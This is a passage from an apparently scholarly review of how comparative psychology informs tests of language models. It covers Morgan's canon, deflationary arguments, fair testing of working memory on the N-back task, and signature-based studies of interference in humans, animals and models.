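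Both models accounted for the results of 28 experiments. Voudouris thinks that looking for a simpler explanation was useful because it led the researchers to invent the second model, but that simplicity is no reason to believe that model over the other. Without that search, perhaps nobody would have noticed that the 28 experiments could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Voudouris, Farrar, Cheke and Halina surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists for *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025). According to Halina, the respondents did not appear to see the canon as drawing a line between association and cognition, although much of the criticism of the canon assumes that comparative psychologists use it that way. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, concludes from the survey that researchers still value the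 canon but apply it more flexibly than in the past.

In a survey of 210 researchers, *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar and colleagues, 2021) found that over 70% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that Morgan's canon is important when interpreting experiments. But many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly, and most of its defenders had a more particular principle in mind, such as parsimony. An appeal to the canon therefore settles little by itself, since people may mean different rules by it.

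### What counts as lower in a language model

Matrix multiplication cannot explain why some models fall short, even though it makes up nearly all of a transformer's computation and may therefore look like the lowest explanation available for anything a transformer does. The description is just as true of a model that succeeds, such as the small transformer that Xiong and colleagues trained.

Researchers who study chimpanzees treat associative learning, not "neurons firing", as the lower rival to causal reasoning. Both are accounts of how an animal processes information, and neurons would carry out either one. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recommend comparing humans and models at this same level, the level of the algorithm. They point out that if the definition of a capacity includes its physical implementation, a silicon system lacks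 the capacity by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

A lower explanation of a model's score has to be another account of what the model does with the letters. For example, the model might answer "match" whenever the current letter has appeared recently, regardless of its exact position. This is cruder than keeping an ordered list and would produce different mistakes.

It isn't obvious which explanation is more cautious, because the claim being tested is that the model has a limit. Suppose a model fails a 3-back task. Saying that it misread the instructions attributes less humanlike psychology to it than saying that it has limited working memory, but also leaves open the possibility that its memory is excellent. A researcher who wants to avoid anthropomorphism may therefore start with the first explanation, while one who wants to avoid overrating the model may start with the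 second.

### Whether a mechanism replaces a capacity

If researchers had traced every step by which a model answers N-back questions, and could predict each of its errors on new sequences, a sceptic could fairly ask what the term "limited working memory" would add. On this view, the term is worse than useless, because it leads people to make predictions from human research that may be wrong for the model, such as that it has a short digit span.

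The opposing view starts from what we accept about people. A complete account of the neurons at work while you calculate a tip would explain how you remembered the bill, rather than show that you never did. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about language models in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that a mechanistic explanation makes a psychological one superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanistic explanation is better.

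Whether an explanation by mechanism competes with an explanation by capacity depends on what the mechanism does. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to calculate, was reading bodily cues. This explanation replaced the claim that he could calculate, because nothing in the process added numbers. If a model had a mechanism that fetched the letter from N positions back and compared it with the current one, that mechanism would be how the model exercised the capacity, whatever arithmetic it used. A mechanism that answered according to how common each letter was would replace the capacity as an explanation, because it would not use the letter from N positions back. Researchers can look for such mechanisms by intervening on a model's internal vectors.

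Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some mechanistic or training-based explanations do compete. Language models learn from text full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains how a model can produce such descriptions without having experiences. The same reasoning applies to a model that says it lost track of the letters, and to Qwen3-30B-Thinking's short digit span when Wang and colleagues told it to behave like a human participant. But imitation is a much less natural explanation when the instructions only ask for correct answers.

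### "It's just predicting the next token"

The most common dismissal of psychological claims about language models is that the models are "just next-token predictors". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such arguments "Justaism", a term they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They note that evolution shaped people to reproduce, so one could call us "just next-child producers". That would not show that people cannot think, because a simple goal can produce a complicated system. The "next-token predictor" label is also often inaccurate, since many developers go on to train their models with human feedback and with rewards for correct answers.

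The comparison with evolution shows that one argument against cognition in models is bad, but it isn't evidence that models have cognition, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it is. Evolution also produced bacteria, so researchers have to find out case by case whether a simple goal has led to a sophisticated system.

Hussain and colleagues also discuss the argument that a model is "just a machine". If cognition is human by definition, this argument is valid but doesn't show how models work. A milder version is that people see minds in machines too readily and should therefore demand strong evidence. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a risk but add that people also tend to think of their own minds as unique. They therefore recommend stating in advance which form of cognition is at issue and how to test for it.

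Grzankowski and colleagues add that "next-token prediction" describes many different tasks. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model has to produce the answer to a sum, which it might calculate or recall from a memorised line. The description fits both methods. It would also fit a model that scored perfectly at 6-back and one that scored at chance, so no one could have used it to predict that Gong's models would do worse as N rose.

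They argue that psychological explanations are more informative because they predict how a system will behave on other tasks. If a model passes one test of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe or want) because it has that ability, it should pass different tests of it too. These predictions can fail, though. "Limited working memory", in the sense of a small store, predicts a short digit span, which many models do not have. The term can be more informative than "next-token prediction" only if its defenders are willing to narrow or withdraw it after such a result.

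Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds, to describe it as a test that someone could run, and to accept the same result as evidence in a human or an animal. The demand is fair and applies equally to anyone who claims that a model has a working memory limit.

### Two biases and a fallacy

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways people judge models unfairly by human standards. One is "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. They distinguish competence, which is what a system can compute under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well it does on a given occasion. A model may have the competence and still fail, for example because the test also requires something unrelated to the ability.

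Interference inside the network may also cause the failure. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2022 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of small transformers that learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks developed a method that worked for any sum, but for a time they still got new sums wrong because answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it. Anyone judging the networks by their answers during that period would have concluded that they had learned no general method.

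A third possible cause is a shortage of computation. A model that fails a problem can often solve it when allowed to write out intermediate steps, and Millière and Rathkopf count this as evidence that the model already had the competence. The argument is less clear for working memory, because a shortage of computation may be what the test is meant to measure. A student who needs pen and paper for long division may understand division and still have a limited working memory.

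The other bias they describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution isn't genuine if it differs from the human one. A network that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no human adds that way. A network that has only memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, worry about the opposite mistake, reading humanlike mechanisms into humanlike results. They call this an "ascription fallacy", and LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a model is humanlike. Their main case is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B (2024) that researchers trained further on over ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it in 2025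 as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. But its training rewarded agreement with human choices, so the agreement is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could have produced it.

They also compared Centaur with other language models on the two-step task, which psychologists use to study how people learn from rewards. The other models had no special training on the task, only access to a description of its structure. They matched the human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the remaining differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that Centaur's fit reveals nothing special about its mechanism, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is unlike ours, because the other models were also language models and nobody had established how they solved the task.

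The point about training applies less to the N-back results, because developers trained GPT-2 and Pythia on general text, not on records of people's choices in experiments. If the models' scores resemble human ones, that still needs explaining, though it might well come from a different mechanism.

Da Pelo and colleagues may seem to commit the chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf describe, partly because the two papers are about different claims. Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI systems to aeroplanes, whose flight doesn't explain how birds fly. This comparison is a good objection to the claim that a model's working memory limit arises in the same way as a human's, but not to the claim that the model holds information and uses it, since aeroplanes do fly.

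They do disagree about the word "cognitive", which Da Pelo and colleagues would reserve for systems that also resemble humans in structure. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the resemblance can never be complete, since a perfect model of a cat would be a cat. They treat it as a matter of degree, so they need to say how much is enough. Animal research suggests that they shouldn't require much. Scientists attribute episodic-like memory (memory for what happened, where and when) to both scrub jays and cuttlefish, whose lineages separated over 550 million years ago, without requiring the two brains to work alike.

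### When a simpler rival comes first

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, helps to show when a lower explanation deserves priority. If L is the lower explanation, H the higher one and D the data, then

$$\frac{P(L \mid D)}{P(H \mid D)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid L)}{P(D \mid H)}$$

The last fraction compares how strongly the two explanations predicted the data. If they predicted it equally well, the fraction is 1, and any preference for L must come from what researchers knew beforehand. If earlier evidence made L three times as likely as H, L is still three times as likely after the experiment. That is a good reason to test L next, but H still has a one in four chance of being right if these are the only two candidates.

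If a simpler rival explanation is specific enough to make predictions, has support from evidence other than the disputed result, and predicts the same data as the claim it challenges, researchers should test it before they accept the claim. They need not believe it in the meantime.

Consider the crude rule of answering "match" whenever the current letter appears anywhere among the last N letters. A subject who follows it remembers every letter perfectly but ignores order. With letters drawn at random from a set of eight, this subject catches every true match, and the false-alarm rate is

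$$F = 1 - \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{N-1}$$

This is 0 at N = 1, about 13% at N = 2, 23% at N = 3 and 49% at N = 6. The subject gets worse as N rises even though it hasn't exceeded any capacity. A falling score is therefore not enough to show a capacity limit, and anyone who claims one has to exclude this rule or something like it. The table applies the three conditions to this rival explanation and three others.

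| Rival explanation of a falling N-back score | Specific? | Independently supported? | Predicts the fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only multiplies matrices | No | Yes, for every transformer | No, it fits any score |
| The model only predicts the next token | No | Yes, as a description of pretraining | No, it fits any score |
| The model accepts any recent copy of the letter | Yes | Only if researchers find signs of it in that model | Yes |
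| The model treats 3-back as 1-back | Yes | Only if the model shows signs of misunderstanding | Yes |

The explanations in the first two rows are true of transformers but don't need to be ruled out. The other two become serious rivals once there is independent evidence for them in the model being tested. It usually makes sense to check for misunderstanding first, because if the model is doing a different task, its results provide no evidence about its memory for the intended one.

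## Checking that the test was fair and understood

Nearly every test requires more than the capacity researchers want to measure. Someone doing the N-back task needs working memory, but also has to understand the instructions, see the letters, want to do well and press the right key. Psychologists call these extra requirements auxiliary demands. If a subject fails to meet one of them and researchers blame its memory, they commit what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reported that auxiliary demands lower the scores of smaller language models the most. This matters because much of the research on working memory in models uses small ones.

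### Dogs and hidden food

The dogs distracted by the empty container seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, use them as an example of an unfairly low score, because the dogs had to ignore the container as well as work out where the food had gone. A review of dog cognition, *In what sense are dogs special?*, describes how Müller and colleagues separated these two demands. They used a container in trials where the dogs could see exactly where the reward went and so had nothing to work out. The container still lowered the dogs' scores.

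The layout of a test can also mislead. In another version, dogs watched an experimenter put food in one of two boxes at the ends of a beam and then turn the beam. After a half turn, which put the empty box where the full one had been, the dogs chose the right box only 34% of the time. After a quarter turn, they chose it 82% of the time. They had to keep track of hidden food in both cases, so the lower score probably came from the empty box in the familiar place.

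Some tests require no search. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) reports that dogs looked longer at a screen that seemed to pass through an object behind it than at one that did not. They also looked longer at objects that had apparently changed colour or size while hidden.

Even so, many researchers doubt that dogs can follow the movements of an object they cannot see. According to *In what sense are dogs special?*, most recent experimenters think the dogs' successes come from associative learning. A dog might connect a box with food and keep its eyes on the box. The fairer tests removed a bad argument against object permanence in dogs, but researchers still need to explain the successes, as they would failures.

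Apes have seemed worse than dogs at following a person's pointing finger to a cup with food in it, but researchers usually test apes through the bars of a cage and dogs in the open. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs in a child's playpen. When they tested the same dogs with and without the barrier, the dogs used the pointing equally well, but more often chose no cup when they were behind the barrier. When they tested separate groups, the dogs behind the barrier did no better than chance, and again they often made no choice. The evidence on pointing is mixed, but the barrier clearly affected whether dogs chose a cup, and a scorer who counts no choice as a wrong choice would miss this.

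Motivation may matter too. In *People permanence*, dogs could find their owner after the owner had moved unseen from one hiding place to another, but only some dogs could find a stranger. The dogs may have cared less about finding the stranger, or they may keep better track of people they are attached to.

### Ayumu and the students

A chimpanzee called Ayumu became famous for beating people at a memory test. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa showed five numerals at random places on a touchscreen for as little as 210 milliseconds. White squares then covered the numerals, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. Ayumu got about 79% right at 210 milliseconds, and none of nine university students came close. The students got worse as the display time fell from 650 to 210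 milliseconds, while Ayumu's score hardly changed. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

But Ayumu had much more practice. He had been learning the order of the numerals since he was four, and had done an untimed version of the covered-numeral test before the timed one. In the timed test he did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice.

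Matsuzawa was not persuaded, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes him as saying that the test is "something a chimpanzee can do immediately". Ayumu's scores did not depend on display time even in his first timed session, but he had already spent a long time on the untimed version.

But practice may not explain the whole difference. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the test online, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals, 66 players came within five percentage points of Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds or less. This version was somewhat easier, because the five numerals were always 1 to 5 and players could work out some by elimination. With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player at that level got 18% right. Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight numerals.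 Ayumu may therefore have a real advantage on long displays, although hardly any of the players had practised as much as he had.

An advantage on this test would still not mean that chimpanzees have better working memory in general. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviewed a range of experiments and estimated chimpanzees' capacity at 2 ± 1 items, compared with Miller's 7 ± 2 for people. The estimate is based partly on how chimpanzees crack nuts, a task whose auxiliary demands are quite different from those of this test.

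### Varying the conditions

Researchers usually can't match two species on everything except the ability they are testing. For example, nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed varying such conditions instead, a method he called control by systematic variation. If fish learn a task more slowly than rats at every level of hunger tested, hunger probably isn't the reason. Researchers can also vary the size of the reward, the visibility of the objects or the kind of response they require.

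Euan Macphail took the idea much further in 1982, arguing that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any non-human vertebrates, because perception, motivation or the response required might explain every difference in their scores. No experiment could refute this position, because someone can always suggest another condition to vary. A more workable rule is to ask critics to name a particular auxiliary demand and predict what will happen when researchers remove it. Müller and colleagues did this for dogs in their container experiment.

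Checking that a test was fair is much easier with models than with animals, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition each time. Voudouris and colleagues recommend varying tokenization, input format and task structure before concluding that a model lacks an ability. They give the example of long addition. If software groups the digits of 1234567 from the left, the model receives 123, 456 and 7. If it groups them from the right, the model receives 1, 234 and 567, which line up with the millions, thousands and units of other numbers. Grouping from the right can greatly improve a model's arithmetic.

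### How GPT-3.5 got a capacity of three

Gong, Wan and Wang estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) had a working memory capacity of about three, using a test that required several things besides working memory. The basic instructions described the task in words, without a worked example. The model could answer only "m" for a match or a dash for anything else, so a reader can count its mistakes but can't tell which earlier letter it was comparing with the current one.

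Gong and colleagues also tested a version in which they told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right, and another in which they asked it to reason step by step. Scores still fell to a d′ of around 1 by 3-back, which they took as evidence of a basic limit. But in the reasoning version, they told the model to explain itself after answering, when the explanation could no longer affect that answer. Feedback, which usually helps people, didn't seem to help either, since d′ at 2-back was reliably above 1 without feedback but not with it.

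The estimate also depended on the materials. In a spatial version, the model had to say whether an X was in the same square of a grid as it had been N steps earlier. Even at 2-back, d′ was not reliably above 1 on a grid of 9 squares, but it was on a grid of 49. The model had to remember the same number of positions on both grids. Gong and colleagues suggest that the larger grid caused less interference, which is plausible because an X that moves at random returns to a recent square much less often when there are 49 squares.

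Gong and colleagues also tested seven other models on the basic letter task. GPT-4 (2023) had a d′ above 1 on all thirty of its 3-back sequences, and they did not test it at higher N because of the cost. The other six were versions of Bloomz, ChatGLM and Vicuna from 2022 and 2023, and their scores showed no reliable change between 1-back and 3-back. Gong and colleagues say these models have a very low working memory capacity. But even a subject with very little working memory should do better on 1-back than on 3-back, so the flat scores suggest that these models weren't really doing the task.

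### Which letter the model was using

Hu and Lewis repeated the letter task with the same sequences but made each model name the letter it was comparing, in answers such as "k and t are different". Each test began with an example sequence of 24 letters with the correct answers. All eight models named the right letter every time at 1-back. The table shows how often they did so at 2-back and 3-back.

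| Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B (2024) | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen1.5 32B (2024) | 14% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen2 72B (2024) | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 99% | 93% |

Hu and Lewis then studied one weak, one middling and one strong model in detail. The weak one, Qwen1.5 14B, named the immediately preceding letter nearly every time, whether the instructions asked for 2-back or 3-back. In other words, it was doing 1-back almost perfectly. Even its few right answers fit this explanation. "None" is the correct comparison for the first letter whatever N is, and with twenty letters in use, neighbouring letters are the same about one time in twenty. A model that always did 1-back would therefore get about

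$$\frac{1}{24} + \frac{22}{24} \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 9\%$$

right on a 2-back sequence. As Hu and Lewis point out, we would say that a person who made these errors had misunderstood the task.

To check this, they looked at probabilities as well as answers. They gave each model 2-back instructions, followed by the answers someone doing 1-back, 2-back or 3-back would give, and measured the probability it assigned to each set. For Qwen1.5 14B, the 1-back answers were the most probable, with or without the worked example. For Gemma 2 27B, the 1-back answers were the most probable after the instructions alone, but the 2-back answers became the most probable when the example was added. For Llama 3.1 70B, the 2-back answers were the most probable after the instructions alone. The results for 3-back were similar.

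Hu and Lewis also tried a practice session closer to the one human participants get. They gave the models sequences of four letters, corrected the answers, and started the real test only after two correct responses in a row. Qwen1.5 14B never managed this in ten attempts at either 2-back or 3-back. In the 2-back transcript, it began to copy the wording of the corrections, adding "The letter 2 steps ago was v" to an answer when v was the letter one step back. This is strong evidence that its low score came from misunderstanding the task, because a 2-back sequence of four letters puts very little load on memory.

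### Starting correctly and then drifting

Gemma 2 27B, the mid-performing model, usually began with the right task. On 2-back sequences, its answers gradually shifted towards 1-back, which became the more common choice about halfway through. On 3-back sequences, it soon switched to 2-back. Averaging over the whole sequence hides this change and makes the model's memory look steady but mediocre.

A model reads its own earlier answers as part of its input, so one mistake can make the next more likely. Hu and Lewis tested this by writing the earlier answers themselves. The more 1-back answers they included, the more often Gemma went on to do 1-back, despite the instructions and the worked example. Correct answers had a weaker effect in keeping it on the right task. Its own errors therefore explain only part of the drift, since it still drifted towards the easier task when all the earlier answers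 were correct.

Hu and Lewis conclude that GPT-3.5 drifted as well. Its average scores were close to Gemma's, but they present step-by-step results only for Gemma, so the evidence about GPT-3.5 is less direct. Gong's 2026 study of fifteen models included a control for this kind of drift.

It is also debatable whether drifting counts as a failure of working memory. It doesn't if working memory is storage, but under the executive attention hypothesis, a person who slipped from 3-back into 2-back would be showing a working memory limit. Drift is therefore good evidence against the claim that GPT-3.5 can hold three letters, but much weaker evidence against the claim that its control of the task is limited.

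### What happened to the best model

Misunderstanding the task can't explain all the poor results, because Llama 3.1 70B did the right task and still got worse as N rose. It named the right letter 75% of the time at 8-back, 66% at 9-back and 57% at 10-back. At 10-back, 72% of its "identical" or "different" verdicts were correct, not much better than the 67% it would have scored by always answering "different".

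Hu and Lewis then gave the model worked examples of increasing difficulty before each test, from 1-back up to the level being tested. Its retrieval rose to 80% at 8-back and 9-back, and 72% at 10-back. Some of the earlier decline therefore came from how they had introduced the task. It is unclear whether the gradual increase in difficulty helped, though, because at 10-back the model had ten worked sequences instead of one, and more examples alone might have been enough to produce the improvement.

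Even with this help, Llama 3.1 70B named the wrong letter more than a quarter of the time at 10-back, compared with 1% at 2-back without the help. For every N up to 9, it gave the highest probability to the correct set of answers, and the probability of other sets fell evenly as they got further from N. Hu and Lewis reasonably take this as evidence that the model understood the task. It therefore had a genuine load effect, but their experiments don't show what caused the effect.

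They also looked at the attention weights, expecting better models to put more weight on the letter N positions back. This held for the Qwen models. During a 2-back test, the best attention head in Qwen2 72B put an average of 72% of its weight on the correct letter, compared with 39% in Qwen1.5 14B. But no head in Llama 3.1 70B exceeded 9%, although it did better at the task. A low weight on the correct letter is therefore not a reliable sign that a model will fail to retrieve it.

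In an early version of their paper, Hu and Lewis wrote that poor performance reflects limited understanding and task maintenance "instead" of a memory limit. In the published version, they wrote that it does so "at least in part", which fits the evidence better. They showed that a falling score doesn't imply a capacity of three and that the weakest model they studied was doing a different task, but they didn't show that models have no memory limit.

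### A checklist for tests of models

The same kinds of fault can affect most psychological tests of language models, and each has a characteristic symptom.

| Fault | Symptom | Way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | The errors are correct answers to a different task. | Make the model name the item it used. |
| Tokenization | Scores change when software divides the same text differently. | Space out the characters or use other symbols. |
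| Answer format | Scores change when the model may write more or less. | Compare several formats. |
| Refusals | Answers are missing or unusable, often in one condition. | Count them separately from wrong answers. |
| Earlier errors fed back | The model starts well, then repeats one kind of error. | Replace its earlier answers with correct ones. |
| Prompt wording | Paraphrased instructions give different scores. | Report the spread across several wordings. |
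| Test items in the training data | The model does better on published items than on new ones that are equally hard. | Write new items. |
| Unequal practice | The gap between people and models shrinks when the weaker group practises. | Vary the amount of practice for both. |

Refusals can distort even a good measure like d′. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, for a d′ of about 2.0, but then fails to give a usable answer to a quarter of the letters. If the scoring software counts those as "no match", the hit rate falls to 0.63 and the false-alarm rate to 0.12. This lowers d′ to about 1.5, although the model's memory hasn't changed. If refusals become more common as N rises, the falling d′ will look like a capacity limit.

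A change in the answer format can help a model too much. When Hu and Lewis had the models write out the most recent letters before each comparison, even the weakest models improved greatly. This format makes the task explicit, so it may have corrected the misunderstanding. But it also lets the model do the task in small written steps, while people in an N-back experiment don't have time to recite the letters. Hu and Lewis therefore treat the result as a comparison, not as a better measurement of the same thing.

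Prompt wording raises a similar problem. Hu and Lewis acknowledge that a better prompt than theirs might exist. A researcher who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score has measured what the model can do with ideal instructions, whereas human participants usually get one set. Either score can be useful, as long as nobody compares a model's best score with an average human one.

Most of these faults make a model look worse than it is, but test items in the training data make it look better and could hide a real limit. N-back is less vulnerable to this than tests built on short stories, because anyone can generate new random letter sequences. But Gong and colleagues published their sequences, so it makes sense to test newer models on new ones.

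Giving people and models the same practice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The practice session with corrections was closer to what human participants get, but Llama 3.1 70B scored only 62% at 3-back after it, compared with 93% after the single worked example. Gemma 2 27B gained four percentage points at 2-back and lost five at 3-back. Such sessions help people understand the task, but they also add several short sequences, and possibly some wrong answers, to the text a model reads during the test.

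## Comparing patterns of error instead of scores

Even a fair test can leave the cause of a low score unclear. Llama 3.1 70B understood the N-back task but still got worse as N rose. A small memory store, competition between letters or a poor sense of position could each have caused the decline. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a many-to-one mapping problem, because many processes can produce the same behaviour. They think researchers have relied too much on success testing, which only checks whether a subject can solve a problem. In signature testing, researchers focus instead on signatures, such as characteristic errors and biases.

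Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, used this approach with twelve New Caledonian crows. Food lay on a platform inside a clear box, and the crows learned to collapse the platform by pushing it with their beaks. The experimenters then put a tube on top of the box and laid small blocks around it. In an earlier study, some crows in this situation began dropping stones down the tube without training, which looks like insight.

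The crows might have understood that the platform needs a hard enough push, which a heavy falling object provides, or they might have learned only that something has to touch the platform. Both explanations predict that crows will drop things, so success doesn't show which one is right. Neilands and colleagues therefore made half of the blocks too light to work (1 gram instead of 15). A crow that understands force should choose the heavy blocks, while one that has learned only about contact should ignore weight.

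Only two crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a light block, got nothing and gave up. The other dropped light blocks 22 times and heavy ones 12 times. Neilands and colleagues conclude that crows don't use an understanding of force when they invent stone-dropping. Crows that later learned stone-dropping through training chose a heavy block first on 125 of 140 trials, so they could tell the blocks apart. This control makes the choice of light blocks informative, but the conclusion still depends mostly on one bird.

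### When a pattern is informative

A pattern of errors supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations make that pattern unlikely. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has a memory limit on the N-back task or follows the crude rule of answering "match" to any letter that appeared among the last N. The researcher initially thinks the crude rule is four times as likely as a memory limit. The probabilities in this example are invented.

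The model's d′ falls as N rises. The researcher gives this pattern a probability of 0.8 if the model has a memory limit and 0.7 if it follows the crude rule. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

or 2 to 7. The probability of a memory limit has gone from 20% to 22%, so the experiment has barely changed anything.

Next, the researcher looks only at the true matches and finds that the model misses more of them as N rises. A memory limit again gives this pattern a probability of 0.8. But the crude rule catches every true match, so a model following it would miss more matches only through occasional slips. The researcher gives that a probability of 0.1, and the odds become

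$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 2$$

or 2 to 1 in favour of a memory limit.

The memory limit predicted both patterns equally well, while the rival explanation's prediction differed between them. A list of similarities between a model and people is therefore weak evidence that the model has the human process until someone estimates how often a system without that process would show them.

The second test would also have been informative if the model had caught as many true matches at high N as at low N. The likelihood ratio would then have been 0.2:0.9, and the odds of a memory limit would have dropped from 1:4 to 1:18.

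### Signatures of human working memory

*Benchmarks for models of short term and working memory* (Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) collects findings that a theory of human working memory should be able to explain. The findings below are the most relevant to language models.

| Signature | Definition | Example in people |
|---|---|---|
| Load effect | Performance falls as the number of items rises. | Most people can repeat five digits but not twelve. |
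| Serial position effect | People recall the start of a list (primacy) and the end (recency) better than the middle. | The first and last items on a shopping list come back most easily. |
| Similarity effect | Similar items are harder to keep apart. | B, D, T, P is harder to repeat in order than R, K, Y, F. |
| Proactive interference | Earlier material impairs memory for later material. | Your old password comes to mind when you need the new one. |
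| Retroactive interference | Later material impairs memory for earlier material. | Learning a new phone number makes the old one harder to recall. |

A load effect is usually the least informative of these, since almost any process gets worse when it has more to do. Interference is more useful because it predicts which wrong answers a subject will give. Someone who has only forgotten a new password should recall nothing or guess, whereas someone with proactive interference should type the old one.

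### Recalling the latest of many values

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun tested proactive interference by giving models a long stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, and the pairs from all categories were shuffled together. The model then had to give the latest value for every category. With 400 values per category, that meant finding 46 right answers among 18,400 pairs.

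Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew. By 400 updates, nearly all the medium-sized models were at zero, while the largest still did fairly well. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As updates increased, more of the wrong answers came from earlier in the sequence, and eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared.

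More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick (2025) got nearly everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with 46, a drop that length alone can't explain.

*When Context Changes* uses a more direct control, comparing lists that kept updating one variable with equally long lists that did not. Qwen2.5 7B (2024) was nearly perfect without the updates, but with them it made 333 errors, 331 of which were old values of the right variable. This is strong evidence of interference in that model, because a model that had lost the value would be unlikely to give an old one nearly every time.

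The models resemble people less in other respects. Wang and Sun cite human experiments in which recall of the latest item stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, apparently because people discard outdated associations. The models showed no such plateau. People also benefit from being told to forget earlier material, but the same instruction barely helped the models.

The shape of the decline also depended on how the list was arranged. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed almost to zero. The steady decline is therefore not a fixed property of these models' memory.

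Wang and Sun found another resemblance to human memory when they made each value longer by joining several words together. People remember long words less well than short ones, and the models also did worse with longer values. Every model scored below 40% with ten-word values, and nearly all scored below 5% with forty-word values. But a system with no memory limit that gets each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get a whole ten-word value right $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time and a forty-word value $0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$ of the time. Accumulated word errors explain the pattern about as well as a memory limit does, so the pattern is little evidence for a memory limit.

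### First values and latest values

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used nearly the same task to compare the two kinds of interference. After reading a stream with 46 categories and 3 to 300 values for each, a model had to give either the first or the latest value of each category. Chattaraj and Raj treated errors on the first value as a sign of retroactive interference and errors on the latest as a sign of proactive interference, and they used identical streams for both tests. Their main results cover 39 models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

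With 300 values per category, the models got an average of about 25% of first values and 3% of latest values right. Over the whole range of loads, all 39 models did better on first values, but the size of the gap varied widely. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, o1 (2024) got 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) got 178 and 170.

Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the typical human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old memories more than the other way around. They acknowledge that which effect is stronger in humans depends on the procedure, but this is a bigger problem for their claim than they suggest.

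The delay before a memory test can affect how much interference appears. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) had people study two lists of word pairs. Some pairs kept their first word but changed their second, so "fruit–juice" in the first list became "fruit–apple" in the second. Control pairs appeared in only one list. On an immediate test, people recalled the first-list answers less well for changed pairs than for control pairs, an effect called retroactive interference. A day later, that difference had disappeared.

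Proactive interference showed the opposite pattern. When people tried to recall the second list, they mistakenly gave first-list answers more often after a day than immediately. However, correct recall was not reliably lower for changed pairs than for controls at either time. According to Cox and colleagues, this fits decades of research in which retroactive interference is greater on immediate tests and proactive interference is greater on delayed ones.

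People don't always show the order that Chattaraj and Raj treat as typical, even after a short delay. Bramão, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding contexts are incidentally reinstated during competitive retrieval*, had thirty people learn word pairs, learn new partners for the same words, and then count backwards for 30 seconds before being tested. They showed proactive interference, remembering the newer partners worse than control pairs, but no retroactive interference, since they remembered the older partners no worse than control pairs.

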